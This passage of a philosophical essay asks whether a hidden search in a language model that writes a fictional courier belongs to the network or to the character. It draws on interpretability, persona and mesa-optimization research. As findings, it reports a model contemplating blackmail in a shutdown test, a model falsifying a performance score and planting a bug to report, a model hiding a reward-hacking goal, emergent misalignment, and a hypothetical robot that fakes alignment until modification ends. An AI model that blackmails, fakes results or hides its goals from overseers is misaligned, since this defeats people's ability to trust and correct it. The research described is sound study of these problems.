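In another experiment, researchers gave the network a record of choices between A and B that ended in A. They told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The lens showed "repeat" and the network answered A when the outcome was happy, but the lens showed "switch" and the network answered B when it was sad. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two cases, both answers flipped.

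The prompt mentions both strategies, so the network had two to choose between, and the one it chose controlled its answer. But "repeat if happy, switch if sad" is a rule like H, and someone could follow it without estimating how good A or B would be. The experiment shows that the network represents its decision before it acts, but it doesn't show how the network reached that decision.

A new couplet gave a similar result. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight", and the network wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the network wrote "morning light" instead. Changing the planned word again changed an earlier one, and the method was completely different from the one that had found "rabbit". This is further evidence of planning, though here the researchers supplied the second candidate themselves.

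The best evidence of competition comes from an experiment on ambiguous words. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the vectors of two country names in various proportions and put the mixture in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it was nearly always close to one country or the other and switched abruptly once the mixture passed a certain point. So these networks can represent two candidates and settle on the stronger one. However, a country's strength here depends on its share of the input, not on how well it would serve a goal.

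S would also need room for its candidates. When the network read a list of unrelated words, the lens found only about six of them at a time, and only one or two in a single layer. Six route totals might just fit if different layers or tokens held different ones. The lens also tracks small numbers poorly. Swapping number words often failed, either because the network does these sums outside the J-space or because its directions for numbers don't match those of the words. If Mara's network ran S, this lens could easily miss it.

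### What the assistant leaves unsaid

One of the study's cases is a well-known test in which an assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "scandal", followed by "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. Just before the reply, it showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", among others.

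The network attempted blackmail in none of 180 normal runs. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and other words related to tests, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Its suspicion that the scenario was artificial seems to have been one reason for its good behavior, though it still refused in most runs and gave ethical reasons.

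This looks more like weighing options than the earlier cases do, but much of it has a simpler explanation. An email about a secret affair would make any competent reader think of words like "scandal", even one who never considers blackmail. To show that the model searched, we would need evidence that it considered both blackmail and refusal and chose between them using something like a score. The removal experiment changes how often the model does each, but it doesn't identify such a score. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out another weakness of the experiment. Removing the direction for a word may mainly stop the model from writing that word, and a model that can't write that it is being tested may then act differently.

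In other cases the hidden states seem to contain the motive for an action. Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, but instead edited the file that recorded the score. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. In another run it had to find a bug in some software, failed, and decided to add one and report it. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where it changed its plan, and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug.

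There is also some evidence of a represented objective. Researchers had earlier trained a model to please the automatic graders used in training by exploiting what it believed to be their biases, and to hide this from users. At the start of this model's replies, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal. Of all the findings, this is the closest to the second thing S would need. But a network can represent a goal without using it to score anything, and a multiplication question gives it little to score.

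### "Fictional" behind a character's words

Training a network to act as an assistant changes whose reactions appear in its hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues compared a network before and after this training, using a message from a user whose pain had gone away after they took Tylenol. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, the lens showed the assistant's judgment ("unsafe" and "WARNING") in the trained network while it was still processing the user's message. At the same point in the earlier network, the lens showed only words such as "pain" and "feels".

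Gurnee and colleagues had the assistant play 40 characters, including a demon, a parent and a poet. At the token that marks the start of a reply, the lens often showed "fictional" and "disclaimer". It didn't show them when the model played its usual self, and the network from before the training never ranked either word highly. The researchers suggest that the trained network tracks both that it is playing a part and that the reply isn't what it would normally say.

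If so, a network that writes Mara could represent "this is fiction" while she talks sincerely about her route. The network would then have a point of view that isn't hers, but this wouldn't show that it uses that point of view to choose her route.

One experiment did find a mismatch between a model's preference and what it wrote. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its reply so that it chose the option it had rejected. Right after this opening, the lens strongly showed "BUT". Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had first rejected, so someone who read only the argument would get its preference backward. However, the researchers had made this choice themselves, so there was no hidden decision to find.

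### A place to deliberate

The study takes its title from *global workspace theory*, which says that we become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role. It is small, many parts of the network read from it, and the network needs it more for flexible reasoning than for routine work. For example, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

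Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, consider this a landmark. In their commentary, they treat cases like the fabricated scores as clear signs of a "covert deliberation space". They also note several differences from the brain. In people, a thought enters the workspace suddenly and keeps others out, and an early draft of the study showed nothing like this. (The experiment with mixed countries came after their first draft.) The brain can also keep a thought going by passing signals around in loops, while a forward pass only goes from the bottom layer to the top.

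Finding a space where a network could deliberate does not show that it compares options there. Nanda distinguishes methods that find a network's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the lens in the first group. The lens can show that "nine" came before "seven", but not how the network got from one to the other. Nanda was persuaded that networks have some working memory of this kind, and he and his students reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. The poetry and arithmetic tests, which bear most on planning, failed on that model. He thinks his team's mistakes or the weaker model could well explain this.

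The study describes other limits of the lens. It can only name concepts that are single tokens, and some of its lists make no sense. It also gives words without showing how they are connected, which is a serious problem for finding S. If it showed "14", "18" and "24" along with some stops, we still wouldn't know which total belonged to which route. A habit that training has reinforced strongly enough may also bypass the J-space, so a search that had become routine could leave no trace there.

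Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the lens to look for unfaithful reasoning. They found words whose directions distinguish faithful from unfaithful texts, then followed these through the layers as a model wrote. Averaged over five sets of questions, their detector classified about 75% of texts correctly for a Qwen model and 74% for a Llama model, with faithful and unfaithful texts weighted equally. The best older method scored about 65%. Four of the five sets come from *FaithCoT-Bench*, so the detector may have partly learned what looks unfaithful to the benchmark's expert readers. Even a perfect detector would show only that a text was misleading, not that the network had been searching.

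### How much can one forward pass do?

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row. Running S on three stops needs only six steps, because the network can handle all six routes in parallel. It takes one step to find the lengths of the legs, two to add them, and three to compare the totals in pairs, as six candidates become three, then two, then one. Each step may need several layers.

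Gurnee and colleagues give a rough idea of how much of a network's depth each hidden step takes. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. The lens showed 21, then 42 and finally 49, each in a later layer than the last. The step from 21 to 42 took about 8% of the network's depth. The layers in which the lens finds meaningful words cover a bit more than half the depth, so at that pace they could fit six or seven such steps. This estimate is based on a single sum, so it is weak evidence for a general speed.

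The network can also start early, because later tokens can read hidden states computed at earlier ones. It might add up some of the routes while it is still describing the weather. This lets it do more work in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps, because information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, even between tokens. To get a longer chain, the network has to write something down and read it back in at the lowest layer. This is why removing the J-space hurt the model's performance on school math problems much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once.

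Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested how well models answer questions without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), he asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of questions combining two facts and 34% of those combining three, while the older GPT-4 answered about 10% and 4%. With four facts, every model did little better than guessing. In a separate test on math, he estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a good student about three and a half minutes, and that this time had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the student times, so the figure is approximate, and stronger models have appeared since.

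These results suggest that a current network could run S for three stops without writing anything. Ten stops can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, far too many to add up in one pass. On a straight street, though, Mara's network could still find the shortest route immediately, because H works for any number of stops. If it did, we could be fairly sure that it hadn't compared every route. This is one of the few situations where we can infer something definite about the algorithm from behavior. If the stops were scattered around a town, where H doesn't help, the network would have to write out its comparisons, use a cleverer search, or give a good route that might not be the shortest.

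Some newer designs relax the limit on depth. A *looped* model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, much as the Sokoban network does before it moves. Geiping and colleagues built one with 3.5 billion weights in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), and the user can set the number of loops. Such a model could try one route, reject it and try another before writing the next word of Mara's story.

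It is unclear whether looped language models do anything like this. *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (Lu et al., 2025) examined this same model on arithmetic and found little sign of readable intermediate steps. Extra loops helped only slightly, and far less than writing the steps out. A larger model, or one trained to use its loops better, might search more, but it might also be harder to read. Nanda warns that extensive training on reasoning without words may shift models' hidden states away from the directions that correspond to human language, and the Jacobian lens depends on those directions.

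## What is a character, as distinct from the network that writes it?

If researchers did find a search for Mara's route in the hidden states, they would still have to decide whether the search was Mara's. That depends on whether "Mara" refers to the courier in the story, the network's internal model of that courier, or the pattern of behavior that readers see as the story goes on.

### Three things called Mara

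The courier in the story has whatever properties the story gives her. In *Truth in fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to work out what those are. We consider the possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, and pick the ones that otherwise differ least from our own. Whatever is true in those worlds is true in the story. (Another version Lewis gives compares them with the world as the story's original community believes it to be, instead of with ours.) So Mara has a brain even if the text never mentions it, because couriers in our world have brains. BAC is 14 units long in her story even if nobody in it adds up the legs.

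If the text describes the courier going over all six routes in her head, then she searches in the story. This is true even if the network ran T and looked up the answer, just as a novelist who barely plays chess can write about a grandmaster who calculates ten moves ahead. But nothing in our world carries out the grandmaster's calculation. The 2019 definition requires an optimizer to physically run an algorithm, so the courier in the story can't be one.

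A reason can therefore be true in the story and still be unfaithful. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis writes that a storyteller normally purports to tell the truth about things he knows. If the narrator writes that Mara went west out of tidiness, tidiness was her reason in the story, whatever the network computed. Mara's own explanations have less authority, because characters can lie or be wrong about themselves. The default assistant usually isn't in a story. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, it was answering a real user's question about a real sum, and the claim was false.

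The network's model of Mara consists of whatever hidden states represent her position, traits, beliefs and goals. These are part of a physical computation, so they could be used in a search. But a network needn't plan in order to model someone who plans. We can know a friend well enough to be sure she'll take the bus without checking the timetable ourselves. Similarly, the network could represent Mara as thrifty and get her route from T, or it could run S to work out what a thrifty courier would do.

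The pattern of behavior is what Mara does and writes over the whole text, such as taking BAC one day and ACB the next. A record of finished choices doesn't compute anything, but the network reads the text back, so a written list of totals can be part of a search if it affects what the network writes next.

### A rule and the things it produces

Much early writing on AI safety pictured a system whose behavior all comes from one goal. Networks that predict text didn't seem to fit that picture, because they would write a character with one goal as readily as a character with the opposite goal. The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, calls such a network a *simulator* and the things it writes about *simulacra*.

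The essay compares the network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails, but the exam results describe the students, not the laws. The essay also compares the network to the fixed rule in Conway's Game of Life, which determines when cells on a grid switch on and off. The rule always applies everywhere on the grid, while patterns called gliders travel across it and may later disappear. Similarly, Mara can disappear when the scene changes, while the network continues writing.

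On this view, goals belong to characters. janus's *prediction orthogonality thesis* is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill up to its own limit. janus also argues against treating the network itself as an agent whose goal is to predict text well. We would expect such an agent to steer stories toward easily predictable text and resist being switched off. Training on prediction gives a network no incentive to do either, because it never has to continue its own text during that training, so its predictions don't affect what it must predict next. This argument doesn't cover most current assistants, which have also been trained with reinforcement learning, where a network writes its own text and is rewarded for it.

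The essay also limits its claim to networks that are "inner-aligned", meaning they haven't acquired a goal other than prediction. It leaves open whether prediction could produce mesa-optimizers with other objectives and how anyone would test for them. So we can't use the simulator view to prove that a network has no such goals, because the view assumes it has none.

The Game of Life also differs from a language model in an important way, which is where a search could happen. Each cell's next state depends only on the cell and its eight neighbors. People have built working computers out of patterns on the grid, and if one of these ran a search, every step would be visible there. A language model can take several steps between one token and the next, as it did when it added 36 and 59. A search could therefore happen inside the network, which corresponds to the rule, and never appear in the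 text. janus acknowledges that physics and the things it governs play different roles in the two cases.

### Role play without a settled role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a role, which lets us use words like "believes" and "wants" without taking them literally. They compare the chatbot to an improvising performer because the role isn't fixed in advance. Their example is a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot doesn't choose an object at the start, just as it didn't choose a secret number in the guessing game described earlier.

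Shanahan and colleagues suggest that characters work this way too. At any point the network maintains a *superposition*, a probability distribution over the characters who fit the text so far. Suppose two versions of Mara are equally likely at the start, one who keeps her walks short and one who always sweeps from the west. Her first route, BAC, fits both, so the odds stay even. If we then generated the second day many times, she would take ACB in about half the stories and BCA in the rest. Only the stories where she takes ACB rule out the second Mara.

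If that description is right, there was no fact on the first day about which goal Mara had, so it would be odd to claim that her goal produced her first route. But the superposition may be only a way of describing what the network could write. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network explicitly represents characters.

They also suggest a way to distinguish kinds of falsehood. If we regenerate Mara's explanation and get a new reason each time, the network is making it up. If the reason stays the same, she may be a character who sincerely believes it. If she tells her employer one thing and the innkeeper another, depending on what each already knows, she is a character who lies. These tests cover only Mara's behavior, so even if she passes as sincere, she could be wrong about how the network computed her route.

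Shanahan and colleagues are more definite about the simulator itself, which they say has no agency, beliefs or goals, "not even simulated versions". They were writing about networks before fine-tuning, the further training that turns a predictor into an assistant. They accept that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after fine-tuning.

### Who is in charge of the Assistant?

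In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a network first learns to model many kinds of people and fictional characters in order to predict text. Training it as an assistant then selects and refines one character, whom they call the Assistant. They argue that the distinction between the network and the character mostly survives this further training. They think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as we would those of a character in a novel, even if it is risky to attribute them to the network.

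This account explains *emergent misalignment*, in which networks trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it also became malicious in unrelated conversations. According to Marks and colleagues, the training taught the network what sort of character the Assistant is, and someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. The effect went away when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, as one would expect if writing it on request showed only obedience.

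The account leaves open whether the Assistant is the only source of agency. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean roughly having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about what one prefers. S wouldn't have agency in this sense by itself, because it only picks a route. Marks and colleagues describe several views of where an assistant's agency might lie, and the table applies these views to Mara.

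| View | Where the agency lies | What could explain Mara's short route |
|---|---|---|
| Masked shoggoth | In the network, which plays characters for its own ends | The route serves some alien goal of the network |
| Router | Mostly in the characters, with a little in a mechanism that chooses among them | The mechanism selected a thrifty courier because readers like her |
| Operating system | Only in the characters | Mara wants a short walk, and the network simulates her |
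| Actor | In another character who plays the visible one | Someone with a personality of their own is playing Mara |
| Author or narrative | In an implied author, or in the direction of the story | The plot needs Mara home before dark |

The shoggoth view compares the network to a shapeless monster from horror fiction and the visible character to its mask, so knowing the character isn't enough to predict what the system will do. An actor could also distort a part, as someone playing Hamlet might have him demand higher pay for actors, but a network that resembled an actor would at least have a humanlike psychology. The earlier finding that a network can represent "fictional" while it plays a demon would fit several of these views.

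The router is the most directly connected to search. Suppose training rewards an assistant for keeping users engaged. A simple routing mechanism could learn to switch characters in a way that, as Marks and colleagues put it, "effectively searches over the space of personas" for an engaging one. None of those characters would need to have engagement as a goal.

Such a mechanism could also mislead people without any character lying. In another of their examples, Alice knows about events up to 2025, while Bob's knowledge stops in 2020. Training rewards the network for being knowledgeable but also for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could present a version of Alice who lies, or it could present Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth, when someone mentions the Olympics. Mara, too, could be honest in the story while the text misleads us about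 the network.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor any of these views. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a simple probability question, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. Continuing the user's message after the words "it came up", the network wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it favored whichever side led to the task the Assistant preferred. Before assistant training, the same network typically gave the two sides about even odds.

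A pure predictor of other people's text shouldn't do this. The network may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, or it may have learned to expect outcomes the Assistant prefers. On the operating-system view, some of the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text. In any of these cases, the Assistant's preferences might affect what happens to Mara too.

Other observations count against a strong shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat layout, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. Such text typically shows no sign of a goal that persists outside conversations. This is fairly weak evidence, since a network might have a goal that shows only in some situations.

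Marks and colleagues also argue that training tends to reuse what a network already has, so a network that can already model helpful people can easily become a helpful assistant. This argument is plausible for conversation. But agency can also develop without any characters, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go from nothing by reinforcement learning, and Marks and colleagues expect that far more reinforcement learning would give other sources of agency more chance to develop. They remain uncertain which view is right.

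### Whose thoughts are in a chain of thought?

Marks and colleagues say it is unclear how a network treats an assistant's chain of thought. The network may treat the text as the Assistant's thoughts, or as computation that helps produce the Assistant, who appears only in the final reply.

Suppose a reasoning model is planning a story about a woman named Mara. It might first write, "She should take the shortest route, so that she is home when the letter arrives." This is an author's note, and Mara knows nothing about the letter. In the story, Mara might then think, "I'll start at the western end." It would be a mistake to call her dishonest for leaving out the letter. When a model writes as an assistant, its reasoning and its reply often use the same "I", so a reader can't easily tell the character's thoughts from notes about how to write the character.

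Some models refer to characters in their reasoning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI rewarded versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for giving incorrect advice or insecure code. The original model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was answering as ChatGPT. The retrained versions sometimes adopted another identity in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona. This looks like the network selecting which character to write, but it could also be the new character describing himself.

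### Traits that researchers can turn up or down

The views so far mostly concern how to describe a network that writes characters, but experiments on hidden states show more directly that networks represent some of the traits they give those characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a method that needs only a description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy". An automated procedure generates prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector is the difference between the average hidden states in the two cases, like the "yes" and "no" directions described earlier. Adding the vector to the hidden states strengthens the trait, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. In two small open models, adding the "evil" vector made the assistant talk about unethical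 acts, and adding the "sycophancy" vector made it flatter the user. The "evil" vector was also active before an evil reply began, so the network seems to have represented the character before writing any of his words.

Wang and colleagues looked for the traits behind emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, and its behavior worsened in others. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks hidden states into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they examined the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and identified ten that most strongly controlled the bad behavior.

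The most important of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed their misbehavior. This is good evidence that the network was reusing something it had learned from text about other people. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

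In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the hidden states over up to 1,200 answers for each role. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant. This gives a direction, or axis, that measures how closely a model resembles the usual Assistant at a given moment.

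When one model, Qwen 3 32B, had instructions to be an economist and the researchers asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it in China. Steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant made models less likely to give harmful replies when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. The researchers also tried a gentler intervention, which changes a hidden state only if it has moved too far from the Assistant:

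h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the hidden state's position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves a hidden state at 3 to 5 by adding 2v, and leaves one at 7 unchanged. Applying this in several layers reduced harmful replies to such prompts by nearly 60% in two of the models without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

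Lu and colleagues also steered two networks without assistant training toward the Assistant end of the axis, and the networks then more often continued "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant might. So the Assistant appears to be based partly on human characters that the network had already learned. But the Assistant doesn't seem to persist steadily from one reply to the next. A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message rather than on its previous position, as we might expect if the network infers its character afresh from the transcript.

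These interventions show that a network's model of a character affects what the character does. But they changed broad traits, and even the axis leaves out much of what defines a character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, yet models playing a demon gave more harmful replies.

None of this shows that a character contains a search. Suppose researchers found a direction for thrift, and subtracting it made Mara take a longer route. A network that runs S might choose a larger total, one that runs H might go to the farther end first, and one that runs T might use a different table. So the experiment would show that her thrift affects her route, but not whether anything compared the routes.

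Persona vectors and the Assistant axis both come from averages over many replies, so they would probably not show a search even if there were one. A trait like thrift is present in all of a character's replies, so it remains in the average. The routes Mara considers, and their lengths, change with every street, so they would largely cancel out.

The traits also don't belong to any one character. The "toxic persona" feature responds to many different villains and can affect the assistant too. A direction for thrift might help the network write Mara, the innkeeper, and a miser in another story. If a search used that direction to score routes, its objective would match Mara's goal in this story, but the network could use the same search and direction for all three characters.

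## Does a hidden search belong to the network or to the character?

Nobody seems to have found S in the hidden states of the network that writes Mara, but suppose researchers did. On the first street, S picks BAC, but Mara still explains that she starts at the western end and works east. Her explanation is then false, but there is a real search, which we have some reason to attribute to the network and some reason to attribute to Mara.

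### Two claims to one search

The first reason to attribute the search to the network is that the network carries out every step of S in its hidden states, and none on the page. Mara still takes BAC if we delete her sentence about the western end or replace it with an unrelated remark. The 2019 definition also applies the term "mesa-optimizer" to the trained network, not to a subagent inside it. Hubinger and colleagues add that the algorithm training produces, whatever it is, takes in the input and acts on it. Here, the network, not Mara, reads the transcript and produces the next token.

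The network can also keep generating text without a character. Marks and colleagues cite research in which assistants had to repeat a word such as "company" many times. Some eventually stopped writing as the Assistant and began producing text that looked like training documents.

However, we deleted only Mara's explanation. The network's model of her as a courier who wants a short walk may have strongly affected the choice. If S picks a different route once we remove that model, then Mara in this sense contributed to the choice, even though her explanation did not.

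One reason to attribute the search to the character is that S selects short routes because the network is writing someone who wants to finish early. When the story turns to the innkeeper's accounts, the six totals disappear from the hidden states, and new ones appear when Mara picks up the next day's parcels. Her goal also explains what she does. To predict her next route, we need to know that she likes short walks, and knowing that a network is writing her helps very little.

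Getting home early seems to be Mara's goal rather than the network's. Bereska and Gavves (2023) point out in *Taming Simulators* that stories usually have villains, so a network that predicts stories well will give a hero enemies. Similarly, the network could find Mara's shortest route and then have a flood wash away the bridge on it. This would be self-defeating if the network itself had the goal of a short walk, but it makes sense if the goal is only Mara's.

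S runs only when the network is writing about Mara, but this is weaker evidence that the search belongs to her. A navigation app compares routes only when a user asks for directions, yet the app does the comparing. The strongest reason to attribute the search to Mara is that she seems to provide its goal, much as the user chooses the destination, though she may not do the search herself.

### Replacing Mara with Otto

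We could test this by keeping the network and changing the character. Suppose Otto takes over Mara's job, with the same parcels and starting point. His employer pays him by distance, so he wants the longest route. The table shows the routes we should expect on the two earlier streets, depending on where the search gets its objective.

| Source of the objective | Mara, first street | Otto, first street | Mara, second street | Otto, second street |
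|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character's goal | BAC (14) | CBA (24) | ACB (14) | BAC (24) |
| The network always prefers short walks | BAC (14) | BAC (14) | ACB (14) | ACB (14) |
| The network always puts C first, then follows the character's goal | CAB (19) | CBA (24) | CAB (18) | CBA (19) |

If Mara takes BAC on the first street and Otto takes CBA, the objective belongs to the character, though the machinery is the same for both. If they both take BAC, the preference for short walks belongs to the network, and Mara's thrift only happens to match it. If every courier the network writes puts C first, that goal also belongs to the network.

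We can't tell from Otto's route on the first street alone whether the goal is his own, because CBA is the longest route and also starts at C. We would have to compare his route with Mara's or send him to the second street. There he takes BAC if the goal is his own, and CBA if the network always puts C first.

Even the full set of routes wouldn't show that the machinery had stayed the same, because the network might use a stored table with one column for thrifty couriers and another for couriers paid by distance. If it runs S for both couriers, a single change to the hidden states should affect them in opposite ways. If we raise the total for BAC from 14 to 25, as in the earlier experiment, Mara should switch away from BAC, while Otto should switch to it because it has become the longest. Copying the states that represent Mara's thrift into Otto's story, without changing the totals, should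 make him take BAC at 14. If both interventions worked, we would have good evidence of one search that can use either goal.

Marks and colleagues expect something like this in general. They describe the ability to model characters as a "meta-agency" that a network can reuse with different goals and beliefs. On what they call the operating system view, one could picture the network as having "persona submodules", which contain the logic for simulating characters and produce everything goal-directed in its output. Mara and Otto might then share a submodule that runs S, though nobody has found such a submodule running a search like S.

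The opposite swap keeps the character and changes the network. Suppose we give Mara's story so far to a second network, which runs T and has the right entries in its table. She still takes BAC and likes short walks, and a reader would notice no difference. But the second network doesn't do the search, so S isn't part of what makes her Mara. Likewise, a liking for short walks isn't part of what makes the first network the network it is. Together, the two swaps suggest that the search belongs to the network and the goal to the character.

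Real results might be less tidy, because the network and the character could both influence the score. Suppose training has left the network with a mild bias towards starting at C, so S subtracts 6 from the total of any route that starts there. On the first street, Mara now takes CAB, which scores 19 − 6 = 13, instead of BAC, which scores 14. If we move C from +8 to +12, she goes back to BAC, which scores 18, while CAB scores 27 − 6 = 21. Her own goal matters in both cases, but someone who saw only the first case would think she always started at C.

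Alternatively, a separate step might discard every route that doesn't start at C, and then Mara would start there however far away it was. Marks and colleagues compare changes of this kind to a content filter, and think a network could have one without having any goals of its own. One of their observations may be an example. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text, and it always changed the subject at once. An aversion to harmful text therefore seems to remain even without the Assistant, much as C might come first for every courier. But we can't tell from this whether the network scores possible continuations by how harmful they are or blocks some of them.

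### A goal that comes from the prompt

If the objective comes with the character, someone might object that the network has no objective and so can't be a mesa-optimizer. The 2019 definition requires an objective "explicitly represented within the system", but Mara's wish for a short walk came from the text of a story.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can get information about an objective. Training can build the objective into the network, or the information can come through the input while the network runs. They don't discuss characters. They were writing about the base objective, which is the one training rewards, and they suspected that a network would represent it differently, and perhaps less stably, if it came through the input.

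They also describe a mixed case, in which the network's objective "points to" something in its model of the world. A network could write couriers this way. Training would have given it the general rule "score options by what this character wants", and the story would fill in what the character wants. One of their arguments gives a reason to expect such a rule. A network that can read part of its objective from its surroundings doesn't have to store that part, so specifying the network takes less information. If it has to write thousands of characters, one such rule takes up much less room than thousands of separate goals.

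Such a rule makes it unclear what the mesa-objective is. Hubinger and colleagues describe it both as the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to select between outputs and as whatever objective training found that led to good performance. These are usually the same, but in Mara's story the criterion that selects BAC is length, while training found the rule about following the character's goal.

On either reading, the system represents an objective while S runs, because its hidden states contain six totals and something that selects the smallest. A navigation app likewise represents a destination internally even though the user typed it in. The definition restricts where the objective has to be but not how it got there, so a goal from a prompt fits its wording. It still matters which objective we report, because we can use the general rule, but not "minimizes distance", to predict how the same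 network would write Otto.

The goal can also come from the character's own words. Suppose Mara writes in her notebook one evening, "From tomorrow I'll take the long way round." Later forward passes take that line as input, and the next day S picks the largest total. Her remark about the western end had no effect on her first route, but this remark changes the objective of a later search. The network wrote the notebook too, but its weights are the same as before, so anyone who wanted to know why S had changed would have to read the notebook.

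A network that follows its characters' goals might also have another goal that it isn't acting on yet. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching the top left corner, but its own goal is to reach the top right corner as often as possible. It will run five times, and the programmers can modify it after each of the first two runs, but not later. If it goes right on the first run, they change its goal, and it reaches the right-hand corner only once. If it goes left twice, they leave it alone, and it can go right in the remaining three runs. So the robot reaches the right-hand corner most often if it spends the first two runs acting as if it had the goal its programmers intended.

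A network of this kind could write both Mara and Otto faithfully and pass the test with the two couriers. Hubinger and colleagues think this sort of deception requires the network to have a goal that extends beyond the next weight update, to have some idea of what training selects it for, and to expect the threat of modification to end. S meets none of these conditions because it only compares six routes. If the network did have a hidden goal, we would have to look for it outside S.

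### Two couriers in one scene

Mara and Otto could also appear together, sitting at the same table and each writing down a route for the first street. The network could calculate the total for each of the six routes once, then take the smallest for her and the largest for him. Whether this is one optimizer or two depends on whether we count machinery or goals.

Under the 2019 definition there is one optimizer, as in Hubinger's example of a person who plans a year and then a game of Go. But that person has both goals and can decide which matters more, whereas Mara and Otto want opposite things and neither has to give way. If they had to agree on a single route, the network might need to write an argument between them, and neither goal alone would explain the result.

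*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Luke Marks, 2024) gives a formal model in which each character counts as a separate agent. (He is not the Marks who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*.) The model builds on *Cartesian frames*, which Garrabrant and colleagues developed to describe an agent and its surroundings. A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent could do and a column for each state its environment could be in. Each cell holds the resulting world. Luke Marks adds a dimension for each further agent and treats the characters in a simulation as the agents. Mara and Otto have six routes each, so their table has 36 cells.

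An agent *controls* a fact about the world if it has one option that makes the fact true whatever else happens and another that makes it false whatever else happens. Mara controls whether she walks exactly 14 units, since the route BAC guarantees it and any other route rules it out. She doesn't control whether both couriers go to B first. She can prevent it by going elsewhere first, but she can't make Otto go to B.

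This clearly describes what characters can bring about in a story, but it doesn't help us decide who does the searching. If the network ran T, the table would be the same. Luke Marks also uses "optimization" for the ability to steer events toward preferred states of the world, which is closer to a behavioral criterion than to the 2019 definition. His "simulated optimizers" could therefore be characters whose network never searches.

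### People who misreport their reasons

Mara's false explanation doesn't prove that she didn't choose. If choosing required knowing how you chose, many human choices wouldn't count either.

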